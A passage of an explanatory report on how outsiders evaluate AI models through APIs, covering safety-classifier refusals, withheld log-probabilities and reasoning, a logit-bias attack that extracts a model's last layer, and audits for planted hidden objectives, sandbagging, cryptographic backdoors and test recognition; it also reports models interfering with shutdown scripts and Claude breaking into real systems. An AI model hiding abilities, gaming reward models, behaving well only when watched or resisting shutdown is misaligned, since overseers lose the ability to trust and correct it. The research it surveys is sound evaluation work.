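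In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Fable 5.1 therefore solved about 211 of the 244 tasks it handled alone (86%), while 16 of the 23 tasks with fallback succeeded (70%). The tasks with fallback may have been harder, or the fallback models may be weaker. An evaluator could find out by running a fallback model alone on all 267 tasks and comparing its scores on the two groups.

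When a model refuses almost every question, the remaining answers are nearly worthless as evidence of its ability. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, and only six responses could be scored. Its strict score for naming the right disease first was 0.36%, against 21% to 28% for three other models. That is four correct diagnoses, so counting only the six scored responses would raise the score to 67%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* rightly does not treat its result as a measure of diagnostic ability.

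Even rare refusals can decide a close comparison. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable 5 won by 92.9 points to 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If Tessl had scored those tasks as zero for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 would have needed to average only about 32 points on them to win.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had a similar problem with the older Claude Opus 4. The model refused more than half of the questions in a test of molecular biology methods, but scored higher on those it answered than any other model did on the test. SecureBio therefore limited its main comparison to models that had answered more than half of the questions. This excludes the worst cases, but a model that refuses 40% of the questions can still get an inflated score if it would have done worse on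 those than on the rest.

Reporting a range would be more cautious. The strict score is the lower limit, because without safeguards the model would presumably still solve the tasks it solves now. The upper limit is the strict score plus the refusal rate f, which assumes the model would have solved every task it refused. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the range runs from 56% to at least 93%. Adding more questions would not narrow the range, because its width is the refusal rate.

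### Fallback in the middle of an agent's task

In agent tests, the classifier can interrupt work the main model has already begun. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a refusal and switched to the fallback model partway through. The fallback model then continues from half-finished work, which may help or hinder it. So F is no longer the score Opus 4.8 would get by doing the same tasks from the start.

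The data-analysis company LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 usually began the analysis before a refusal ended it. In the median such case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format common for single-cell data, so the classifiers may have reacted to the data rather than the question. Screening the questions for alarming content therefore may not prevent such refusals. Anthropic also charges for the text the model wrote before the refusal.

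For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model that answered, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. An evaluator who repeats a prompt 100 times with fallback on could therefore count a single classifier result many times. Switching fallback off while measuring refusals avoids this.

Fallback makes the published results of Agents' Last Exam, a test built from long professional tasks, hard to reconstruct. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards affected about 35% of Fable 5's tasks. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures are inconsistent, because the overall rate would be 21.0% if 35% of tasks were diverted. An overall rate of 22.0% would require about 15% to be diverted.

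The results table in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) confirms the 22.0% and gives 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in the same software, but does not split Fable 5's tasks by which model answered them. The public test has only 152 tasks, so the missing percentage point is one or two tasks, and repeated runs or a different way of counting affected tasks might explain it. Of the four figures on Fable 5, only the overall score is safe to use.

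Fable 5 probably would not have placed first on this test even without fallback. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 24.0% of all tasks. On the tasks without fallback, it still led Fable 5 by 23.8% to 22.8%.

### Classifiers that change after the test

A developer can retune a classifier without changing the model or its name. When Fable 5 went back on sale after its suspension in June, the AI company Mercor ran its tests again. On APEX-SWE, a software-engineering test, the score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% for building integrations and from 69.7% to 50.3% for finding faults from a running system's records. Mercor blames the added safeguards. On Mercor's test of general agent work, the score was practically unchanged, at 43.3% against 43.6%. A classifier explains this pattern better than a weaker model does, because a weaker model would probably have scored lower on both tests.

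Refusals depend just as much on the choice of security tasks. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly every cybersecurity question, but when the security company Endor Labs gave 200 security-relevant coding tasks to Fable 5 at its launch, none were blocked. Neither test shows that Fable 5 refuses security work in general.

Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to more models. In June, its *Refusals and fallback* page named only Fable 5. The current version names six models, including the small Haiku 5.5, for which the API offers no automatic fallback. Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, is not among the six, but the page's stated scope is Claude Fable models, so it probably works the same way. The safeguards vary in strictness between models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says Opus 5 addressed complaints that Fable 5 often refused harmless science questions.

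Anthropic now bills customers for biology refusals even when the model has written nothing, because it measures few false positives in that category. It does not bill for such refusals in cybersecurity. LatchBio still found Fable 5.1 refusing harmless biology tasks. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic refers to the volume of false positives, which can be low if few customers ask about biology, even if a biologist is refused every day.

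Evaluators also need to check how their own software handles refusals and fallbacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, a widely used evaluation program. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect has an option to report an error at each refusal instead, and the program records which model answered. It supports fallback only through Anthropic's own API and not in batch mode, so evaluators who use the half-price batch service can't produce a blended score with Inspect.

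### Tests with the safeguards off

Customers can't switch the classifiers off, so measuring what a model could do on the blocked tasks requires a special arrangement. In Anthropic's launch results, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's cyberattack tests when it was set to block requests without falling back to another model. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. An evaluator with an ordinary account could correctly report a score of zero for Fable 5, but that score would greatly understate the model's ability.

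A fallback can hide the difference even more completely. On the programming test ProgramBench, thezvi gives scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, and notes that Fable 5's classifiers block the tasks. If every task falls back to Opus 4.8, f is 1 and Fable 5's blended score is Opus 4.8's score.

A test with the safeguards off is poor evidence of what a criminal with an ordinary account could do, because the criminal would have to get past the safeguards first. Anthropic reports that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test.

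Programs for vetted customers offer intermediate access, which lets an admitted evaluator measure a model's ability in the program's field. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, its program for defenders of important software, and planned to let other cybersecurity organizations apply. It also planned to give a few life-science researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards in place. OpenAI's programs for life-science and cybersecurity customers work similarly.

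*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that Anthropic's safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, but acknowledges that a test without them would describe a product the public can't buy. The criticism is fair for biology and cybersecurity, but overstated for the many subjects where the classifiers rarely intervene. Anyone with a public account can also measure the classifiers' false positives by sending a few hundred harmless medical questions and counting the refusals, and special access wouldn't make the count more accurate.

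## Token probabilities and reasoning text that developers withhold

Safeguards withhold answers on certain subjects, but developers also leave two things out of nearly every reply from their leading models: the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written, and the full text of its reasoning before the answer. Both evaluators and competitors could learn a lot from either one.

### One query instead of 100,000

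APIs that return token probabilities give them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a log-probability of about −6.9. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

Suppose that answering "yes" to some question would be dangerous, and that a model does so once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only text has to count. With n answers and a true rate p, the standard error as a share of p is

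√((1 − p) / (n · p))

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.001, estimating that probability by sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes 0.999 / (0.1² × 0.001), or about 100,000, queries. If the API returns the probability of "yes", one query is enough. With a 100-token question and a one-token answer, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the samples would cost $84 and the single query less than a tenth of a cent.

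The shortcut does not always work. An API that returns only the five most probable tokens will often leave out one with a probability of 0.001. The model may also agree in other words, so the evaluator would have to add up "yes", "Yes" and "Sure". Reasoning models are harder still, because the answer depends on the reasoning before it:

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) · P(answer | r)

When a model reasons before answering, the API could return only P(answer | r), where r is the reasoning the model happened to produce. By the end of that reasoning, this probability is probably close to 0 or 1, so the evaluator would still have to average over many runs to find the overall rate. Log-probabilities would therefore save less work on today's leading models than on a model that answers at once.

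Log-probabilities also allow partial credit on multiple-choice tests. If a model gives 45% to the wrong option B and 40% to the right option C, a test that counts only the top choice scores the answer 0. If the next version gives 46% to C and 44% to B, the score jumps to 1, although the model's probabilities have changed only slightly. An evaluator who scores the probability of the right option would record a rise from 0.40 to 0.46.

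Scoring by probability also removes the randomness of sampling answers, and Charnock and colleagues give lower variance as a reason to let invited evaluators see log-probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, trying each question once adds a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, which scoring by probability would eliminate. The uncertainty from having only 100 questions would remain.

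### A one-letter test for changes

Log-probabilities make it much cheaper to detect changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for a one-token reply with its log-probabilities. Because the values vary a little between identical requests, the researchers repeat the request, average the log-probability of each token, and compare the averages from two dates. They use random reshuffling, as Gao and colleagues do, to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

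To find out how small a change the method can detect, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, adding noise or deleting weights. The method reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the test by Gao and colleagues required the deletion of half of them. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older test. A set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions came close to the new method in overall accuracy, with overlapping margins of error, but would cost $332 a year.

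Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers and flagged 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so the number of false alarms is unknown. It is probably small, because an alarm required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. An alarm is mainly a reason to run a more expensive test, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software.

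A bigger problem is that most APIs don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 60 providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the first token.

### The ordering test for memorized questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether a model's training data contained a benchmark without access to that data. Because the order of the questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If the file was in the training data, the end of one question helps the model predict the start of the next, and the published order becomes more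 probable.

The simplest version of the test computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 shuffled orders. If the published order beats them all, the p-value is 1 in 100. This version can never give stronger evidence than the number of shuffles allows, and a single odd shuffle can spoil it. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into about 50 blocks of neighboring questions, shuffle the questions within each block and compute

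s_i = log p(block i in published order) − average of log p(block i shuffled)

They then use a t-test to check whether the average s is above zero by more than chance would explain. Suppose the published order gains 0.8 on average over 50 blocks, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√50, or 0.28, so the gain is 2.8 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 0.3% of the time.

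To check that the test works, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text containing ten planted benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, about four copies were enough for reliable detection. Missing a single copy may matter little, because in earlier work they cite, one copy barely affected scores.

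They also ran 31 tests on four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found no widespread contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of easy science questions. Across 31 tests, chance would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, so they treat the result as borderline.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and open-weight models with 7 billion weights, and flagged every model but one. Some of those results may be false alarms, because one of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that wasn't trained on it would assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues warn about this problem and urge benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before publishing. The test also doesn't detect training on reworded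 questions or on the sources behind them.

The test needs the log-probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. Most APIs that return log-probabilities do so only for text the model writes. OpenAI's API once had an option called echo that repeated the prompt along with its log-probabilities, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI stopped customers from combining echo with log-probabilities in 2023. None of the three leading developers appears to offer log-probabilities for supplied text today. Companies that host open-weight models may still offer them, but an evaluator who can download the weights doesn't need those companies' APIs.

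An evaluator could try to reconstruct the withheld probabilities by requesting them one token at a time. For 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each, in the published order and 50 shuffled ones, that would take about 5 million queries. The method would also fail wherever the next token was not among the few the API lists. Outsiders can therefore use the ordering test on models whose weights are public, but not on the closed models whose scores attract the most attention.

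### How probabilities gave away part of the model

Developers have a reason to withhold token probabilities. In March 2024, two research teams showed that an ordinary customer could use them to work out part of a closed model.

In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers, g, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying g by a table of weights, W:

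z = W · g

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and g has 4,096 numbers, then those 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 entries of z. The length of g is the model's hidden width, h, and every possible z lies in an h-dimensional subspace. For a toy model with three tokens and a width of 2, all possible scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space.

An attacker can therefore measure the width from outside by collecting the scores for many different prompts and placing them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each new column adds a new direction until there are h of them, and after that every column is a combination of earlier ones. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped at 2,048. Rounding errors leave small nonzero values in the remaining directions, so the attacker computes the matrix's singular values, which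 measure its extent in each direction, and looks for a sharp drop.

The same calculation reveals the last layer. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits Q into U · Σ · Vᵀ, and Carlini and colleagues prove that

U · Σ = W · G

for some unknown square matrix G of size h by h. The attacker therefore learns W up to a change of coordinates.

No API returned all 100,000 scores, but several let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. A large bias B pushes four chosen tokens into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most probable. For each of the four, if y is the log-probability the API returns,

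z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

At four tokens per query, one full set of scores from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the numbers but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layer of those two versions would cost $2,000 to $8,000, and did not attempt it.

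In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. Their measurement indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data can only raise the measured value. They also guessed that the model uses about 7 billion weights at a time, assuming it has ordinary proportions.

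Carlini and colleagues treated recovering the last layer as an attack, but acknowledged that knowing it had no immediate practical consequences and that they saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers. Finlayson and colleagues instead saw a useful tool for customers, because the subspace works as a signature of the model. If the scores change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained all of it. Finlayson and colleagues recommended that developers leave the access in place.

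OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make extraction harder or more expensive. The risk of extraction is a better reason to remove logit biases than to remove log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker with only biases can recover the scores, though slowly, while nobody knew how to recover them without biases. Carlini and colleagues were less sure that removing biases would be enough, because other settings, such as temperature, might also leak the scores.

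### Training on a rival's outputs

Competitors could also train their own models on these outputs. A list of probabilities shows how the stronger model ranks the possible next tokens, whereas a single sample shows only which token came up once. Without log-probabilities, a copier, like an evaluator, needs about 100,000 samples to learn the probability of one rare token, by the arithmetic above.

Reasoning text is similarly valuable because it shows the steps that led to an answer. Anthropic's documentation says that summarizing the reasoning prevents misuse. *The Distillation Game* (2026) studies a less drastic defense, which changes the reasoning text so that a rival's model learns less from it. It also tests whether a person could still follow the changed text, using a language model as judge and human ratings of 30 examples to check the model's judgments. This matters to evaluators because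 text garbled enough to hinder a competitor might also be useless to them.

### What the APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from the start. Customers still paid for the hidden tokens, according to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but according to the company's *extended thinking*, the Claude 4 models returned summaries, and customers who needed the full text had to contact the sales team.

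Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The newer models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. If an evaluator asks the model to put its reasoning in the answer instead, the API may refuse the request.

OpenAI's policy is similar. According to its guide *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, the API provides summaries of the reasoning on request and reports the number of reasoning tokens. Customers may have to verify their organization to see summaries from OpenAI's latest models, so an evaluator might have to choose between reading the summaries and staying anonymous. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries, and a Japanese version, *Gemini が考えています*, says that the API returns only the final output by default.

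Developers of open-weight models have less to protect, because anyone can download the model and read its reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found in March that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned raw reasoning through their APIs. The survey also lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation, so it is worth checking its other entries with a test request.

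OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less clear. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. With reasoning switched off, several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. Another customer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format, which is how many evaluators collect multiple-choice answers. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so it probably returns no log-probabilities.

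| Provider | Log-probabilities | Reasoning text | Models or date covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not with reasoning on; partly available with it off | Summary on request | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | None documented | Summary on request for newer models | Up to Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Unclear; missing from its OpenAI-compatible interface for Gemini 2.0 | Summary on request | Gemini 3.5 for reasoning |
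| DeepSeek | Top 20 tokens | Full | 2025 for log-probabilities, March 2026 for reasoning |
| Qwen | Top 5 to 20 tokens from some outside hosts | Full | 2025 for log-probabilities, March 2026 for reasoning |

### Judging motives from a summary

Full reasoning text would have helped researchers decide which explanation to test next in the dispute over why models interfered with the script in Palisade Research's shutdown tests. It would not have settled the dispute, because the reasons a model writes down can differ from what caused its behavior.

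Reasoning text can also help explain a failure. If a model produces no exploit, its reasoning might contain a complete plan followed by a refusal, or a series of failed attempts. Charnock and colleagues argue that reading the reasoning helps evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits on a model's ability. A customer who sees only a short wrong answer can't tell whether the model was capable of a better one.

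A summary preserves some of this information. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that the hidden reasoning of several Claude models is about five times as long as the summary. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, but the key ideas for solving a problem may not be the ones an evaluator is looking for. For example, a summarizer could reasonably drop a passing remark that the task looks like a test, because it has no bearing on the solution.

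Such omissions weaken any claim that a thought never occurs. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 summaries and finds no remarks about being tested. If the summaries always included such remarks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of runs that contain them. If the summaries included only one in five, the bound would be 5%. The evaluator can't measure the true inclusion rate without the full text. They could estimate it roughly by summarizing an open-weight model's reasoning and counting the remarks that get lost, but Anthropic's or OpenAI's summarizer might behave differently.

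Summaries are more useful as leads. If a summary mentions a plan to get around an instruction, the evaluator can vary the prompt to test whether the behavior follows the stated reason. The wording is the summarizer's, so a quotation from a summary is weak evidence of what the model wrote. Summaries can also help locate mistakes. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a tool that checks reasoning step by step and still works on summaries with dozens of steps, though less precisely. Providers could also add an identity check to summaries, such as the watermark that Zhang and colleagues propose.

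Evaluators should also record missing summaries. According to a forum reply describing OpenAI's internal view in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 sometimes left out the summary, particularly when the request gave the model tools. The gaps would therefore have been mostly in agent tests, where evaluators most want to know why the model acted. The reply says that OpenAI had improved the system for GPT-5. An evaluator who finds summaries for only 60% of runs should report that figure and not assume that summaries of the other 40% would have been similar.

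## What evaluators miss without weights, internal records or unreleased models

A customer who could see the full reasoning text and every token probability would still be judging a model by its output. Casper and colleagues argue that output alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Since 2025, several research groups have tested parts of that argument by hiding flaws in models and asking others to find them.

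### The argument against black-box audits

Evaluators can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones will reveal a problem, and failures that nobody thinks to test for stay hidden. The choice of questions can also make results misleading. For example, a lending model might approve men and women at equal rates in a test but still assess them in a biased way that the test doesn't reveal.

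Casper and colleagues point to the difficulty of studying the filters and the model separately. They also argue that the model's own account of why it gave an answer is often wrong. They add that a black-box test gives the developer little help in fixing a failure, because training on the failed examples may remove those failures but leave their cause in place.

These premises are not equally important to an evaluator with only public API access. An evaluator can prove that a model wrote a working exploit without knowing how to repair the model. Every evaluator has to guess to some degree, because even someone who can read all the weights must decide what to look for, though that person has better ways to look for it.

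Without a model's weights, evaluators cannot compute its gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. An evaluator with gradients can follow them toward a failure instead of trying prompts one after another, and may find a string of gibberish that no person would have thought to write. API customers can get some of this advantage by developing an attack on an open-weight model and sending it to a closed one, which worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Gradients are also harder to use on words than on the pixels of an image, and Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

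White-box access can also provide evidence that a model does not do something, such as tailor its answers to the user's politics. An evaluator who sees only outputs can only collect answers that show no sign of tailoring. One who has the activations can train classifiers on them to predict whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the difference. This is better evidence than a collection of even-handed answers, though the classifiers may just have been poor. An evaluator who can retrain the model can also check whether training on a few examples restores a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed.

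Internal documents help an auditor decide where to look. If a developer collected human ratings from an unrepresentative group, an auditor could use its records to choose which biases to test for. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. An auditor who has seen the developer's own test results can focus on what the developer did not test.

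Casper and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They say that readers need to know what access an auditor had, and that more access allows more scrutiny. Both points are hard to dispute, but they don't establish how much more an auditor would find with greater access.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a game that tests whether auditors can uncover such an objective. They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even by exploiting those programs' flaws. They did this by training it on documents that described invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

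Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective Marks and colleagues had planted. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but one API team is very little evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. The data included documents describing the invented flaws, so a team could find most of what it needed with a keyword search. A developer's real training data may not contain such documents.

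### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviors in an open-weight Llama model, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. They combined each behavior with two methods of planting it and two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

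The investigating agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows selected results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
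| User sampling with varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools worked well only when a second model wrote many different prompts for them. Without the second model, the agent did no better than with chat alone.

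White-box tools helped in some cases. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into recognizable concepts. But it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs by prefilling with varied prompts. None of the white-box tools helped with another behavior, giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. With user sampling, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

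These results weaken the idea that access to weights automatically makes an audit better. They don't show that an ordinary API customer would do as well, because what Sheshadri and colleagues call black-box access includes more than a leading API offers. Text completion and user sampling require control over the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A chat API normally adds those markers itself, so an ordinary customer's result would probably be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

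The comparison is also between individual tools, whereas an auditor with the weights can use all of them. Extra tools made the agent worse mainly when it followed false leads, such as the false confessions that models often made when steered toward honesty. A more capable investigator might waste less time on these. But more access doesn't help much if nobody knows how to use it. On the models that resisted confession best, the average success rate was only 22%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

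### Models that hide an ability

An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities also worries that a model may do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another try to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two of the five had learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the investigators.

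In the first phase, the investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They judged only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Output tests failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also flagged the honest models because of those models' odd habits.

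In the second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved an honest model too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The experiment supports fine-tuning more as a way to measure what a model can do than as a way to detect sandbagging. Customers can't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra, so they can't use this method to measure its capabilities.

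Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model and only one team investigated them, so the study cannot establish how often such tests fail. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to underperform directly. A model that had to reason before sandbagging might reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning text, if the evaluator could read it.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In all these experiments, a cleverer test might have worked. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test can detect certain deliberately planted flaws.

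Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier h that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company could deliver a different classifier, h′, with a backdoor, a hidden way to change the decision:

h′(x) = −h(x) if V(x) = 1, and h′(x) = h(x) otherwise

In this example, x is the application, and h(x) is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. V checks whether certain unimportant digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid digital signature. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The company could then sell rejected applicants a small change to their numbers that turns a refusal into an approval.

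The bank can test h′ on as many applications as it likes, but to notice anything it would have to find one on which h′ and h differ, which means forging a signature. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this in a reasonable time, and the security of software updates depends on the same assumption. At a common level of security, a forger would need about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits. Even seeing several doctored applications would not help the bank construct another.

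The rule of three still holds here. The bank's tests can show that h′ rarely errs on ordinary applications, because applications with a valid signature almost never occur by chance. But someone with the key can create them, and a failure rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't protect the bank against that person.

The proof means that no number of API queries can rule out a backdoor planted in a real model by a skilled and dishonest developer. It is not evidence that any developer has planted one. It also doesn't apply to accidental flaws, which no one has hidden behind a secret key and which testers regularly find. The proof is about classifiers, but the idea extends easily to models that answer prompts, since a provider's server could check each prompt for a signature before choosing a model to answer it.

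Even an evaluator who has the weights can miss a backdoor. Someone who reads the code of h′ might notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from anyone who has the whole model and its training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. These proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and rely on more specialized assumptions.

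Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. A developer could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure using random numbers it had not manipulated. A user could add random noise to every input to destroy the signature, but this works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An API customer can't demand the proof, and adding enough noise to a prompt to destroy a signature may also garble the question.

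### When a model recognizes the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently under test without needing a secret key. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

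A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily behave better during one. Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. When its researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders could not have run that experiment because it requires changing the model's activations.

The effect on a clean test result is easy to work out for the worst case. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining prompts say anything about its ordinary behavior, so after n clean answers the rule of three becomes

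upper bound ≈ 3 / (n · (1 − a))

If a model gives 3,000 clean answers but recognized 80% of the prompts as tests and behaved well for that reason, the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognized all of them, the answers set no bound. An API customer can't measure this share and often can't see the full reasoning text, where a model might mention that it is being tested. Bad behavior is more informative, since a model that writes an exploit during a test has shown that it can, even if it recognized the test.

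Developers also can't be sure how often models recognize tests, despite their internal access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Customers may have a small advantage, because they can build test prompts from their own real work.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, and it discounted the signs that its targets were real.

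### Models and records that are not for sale

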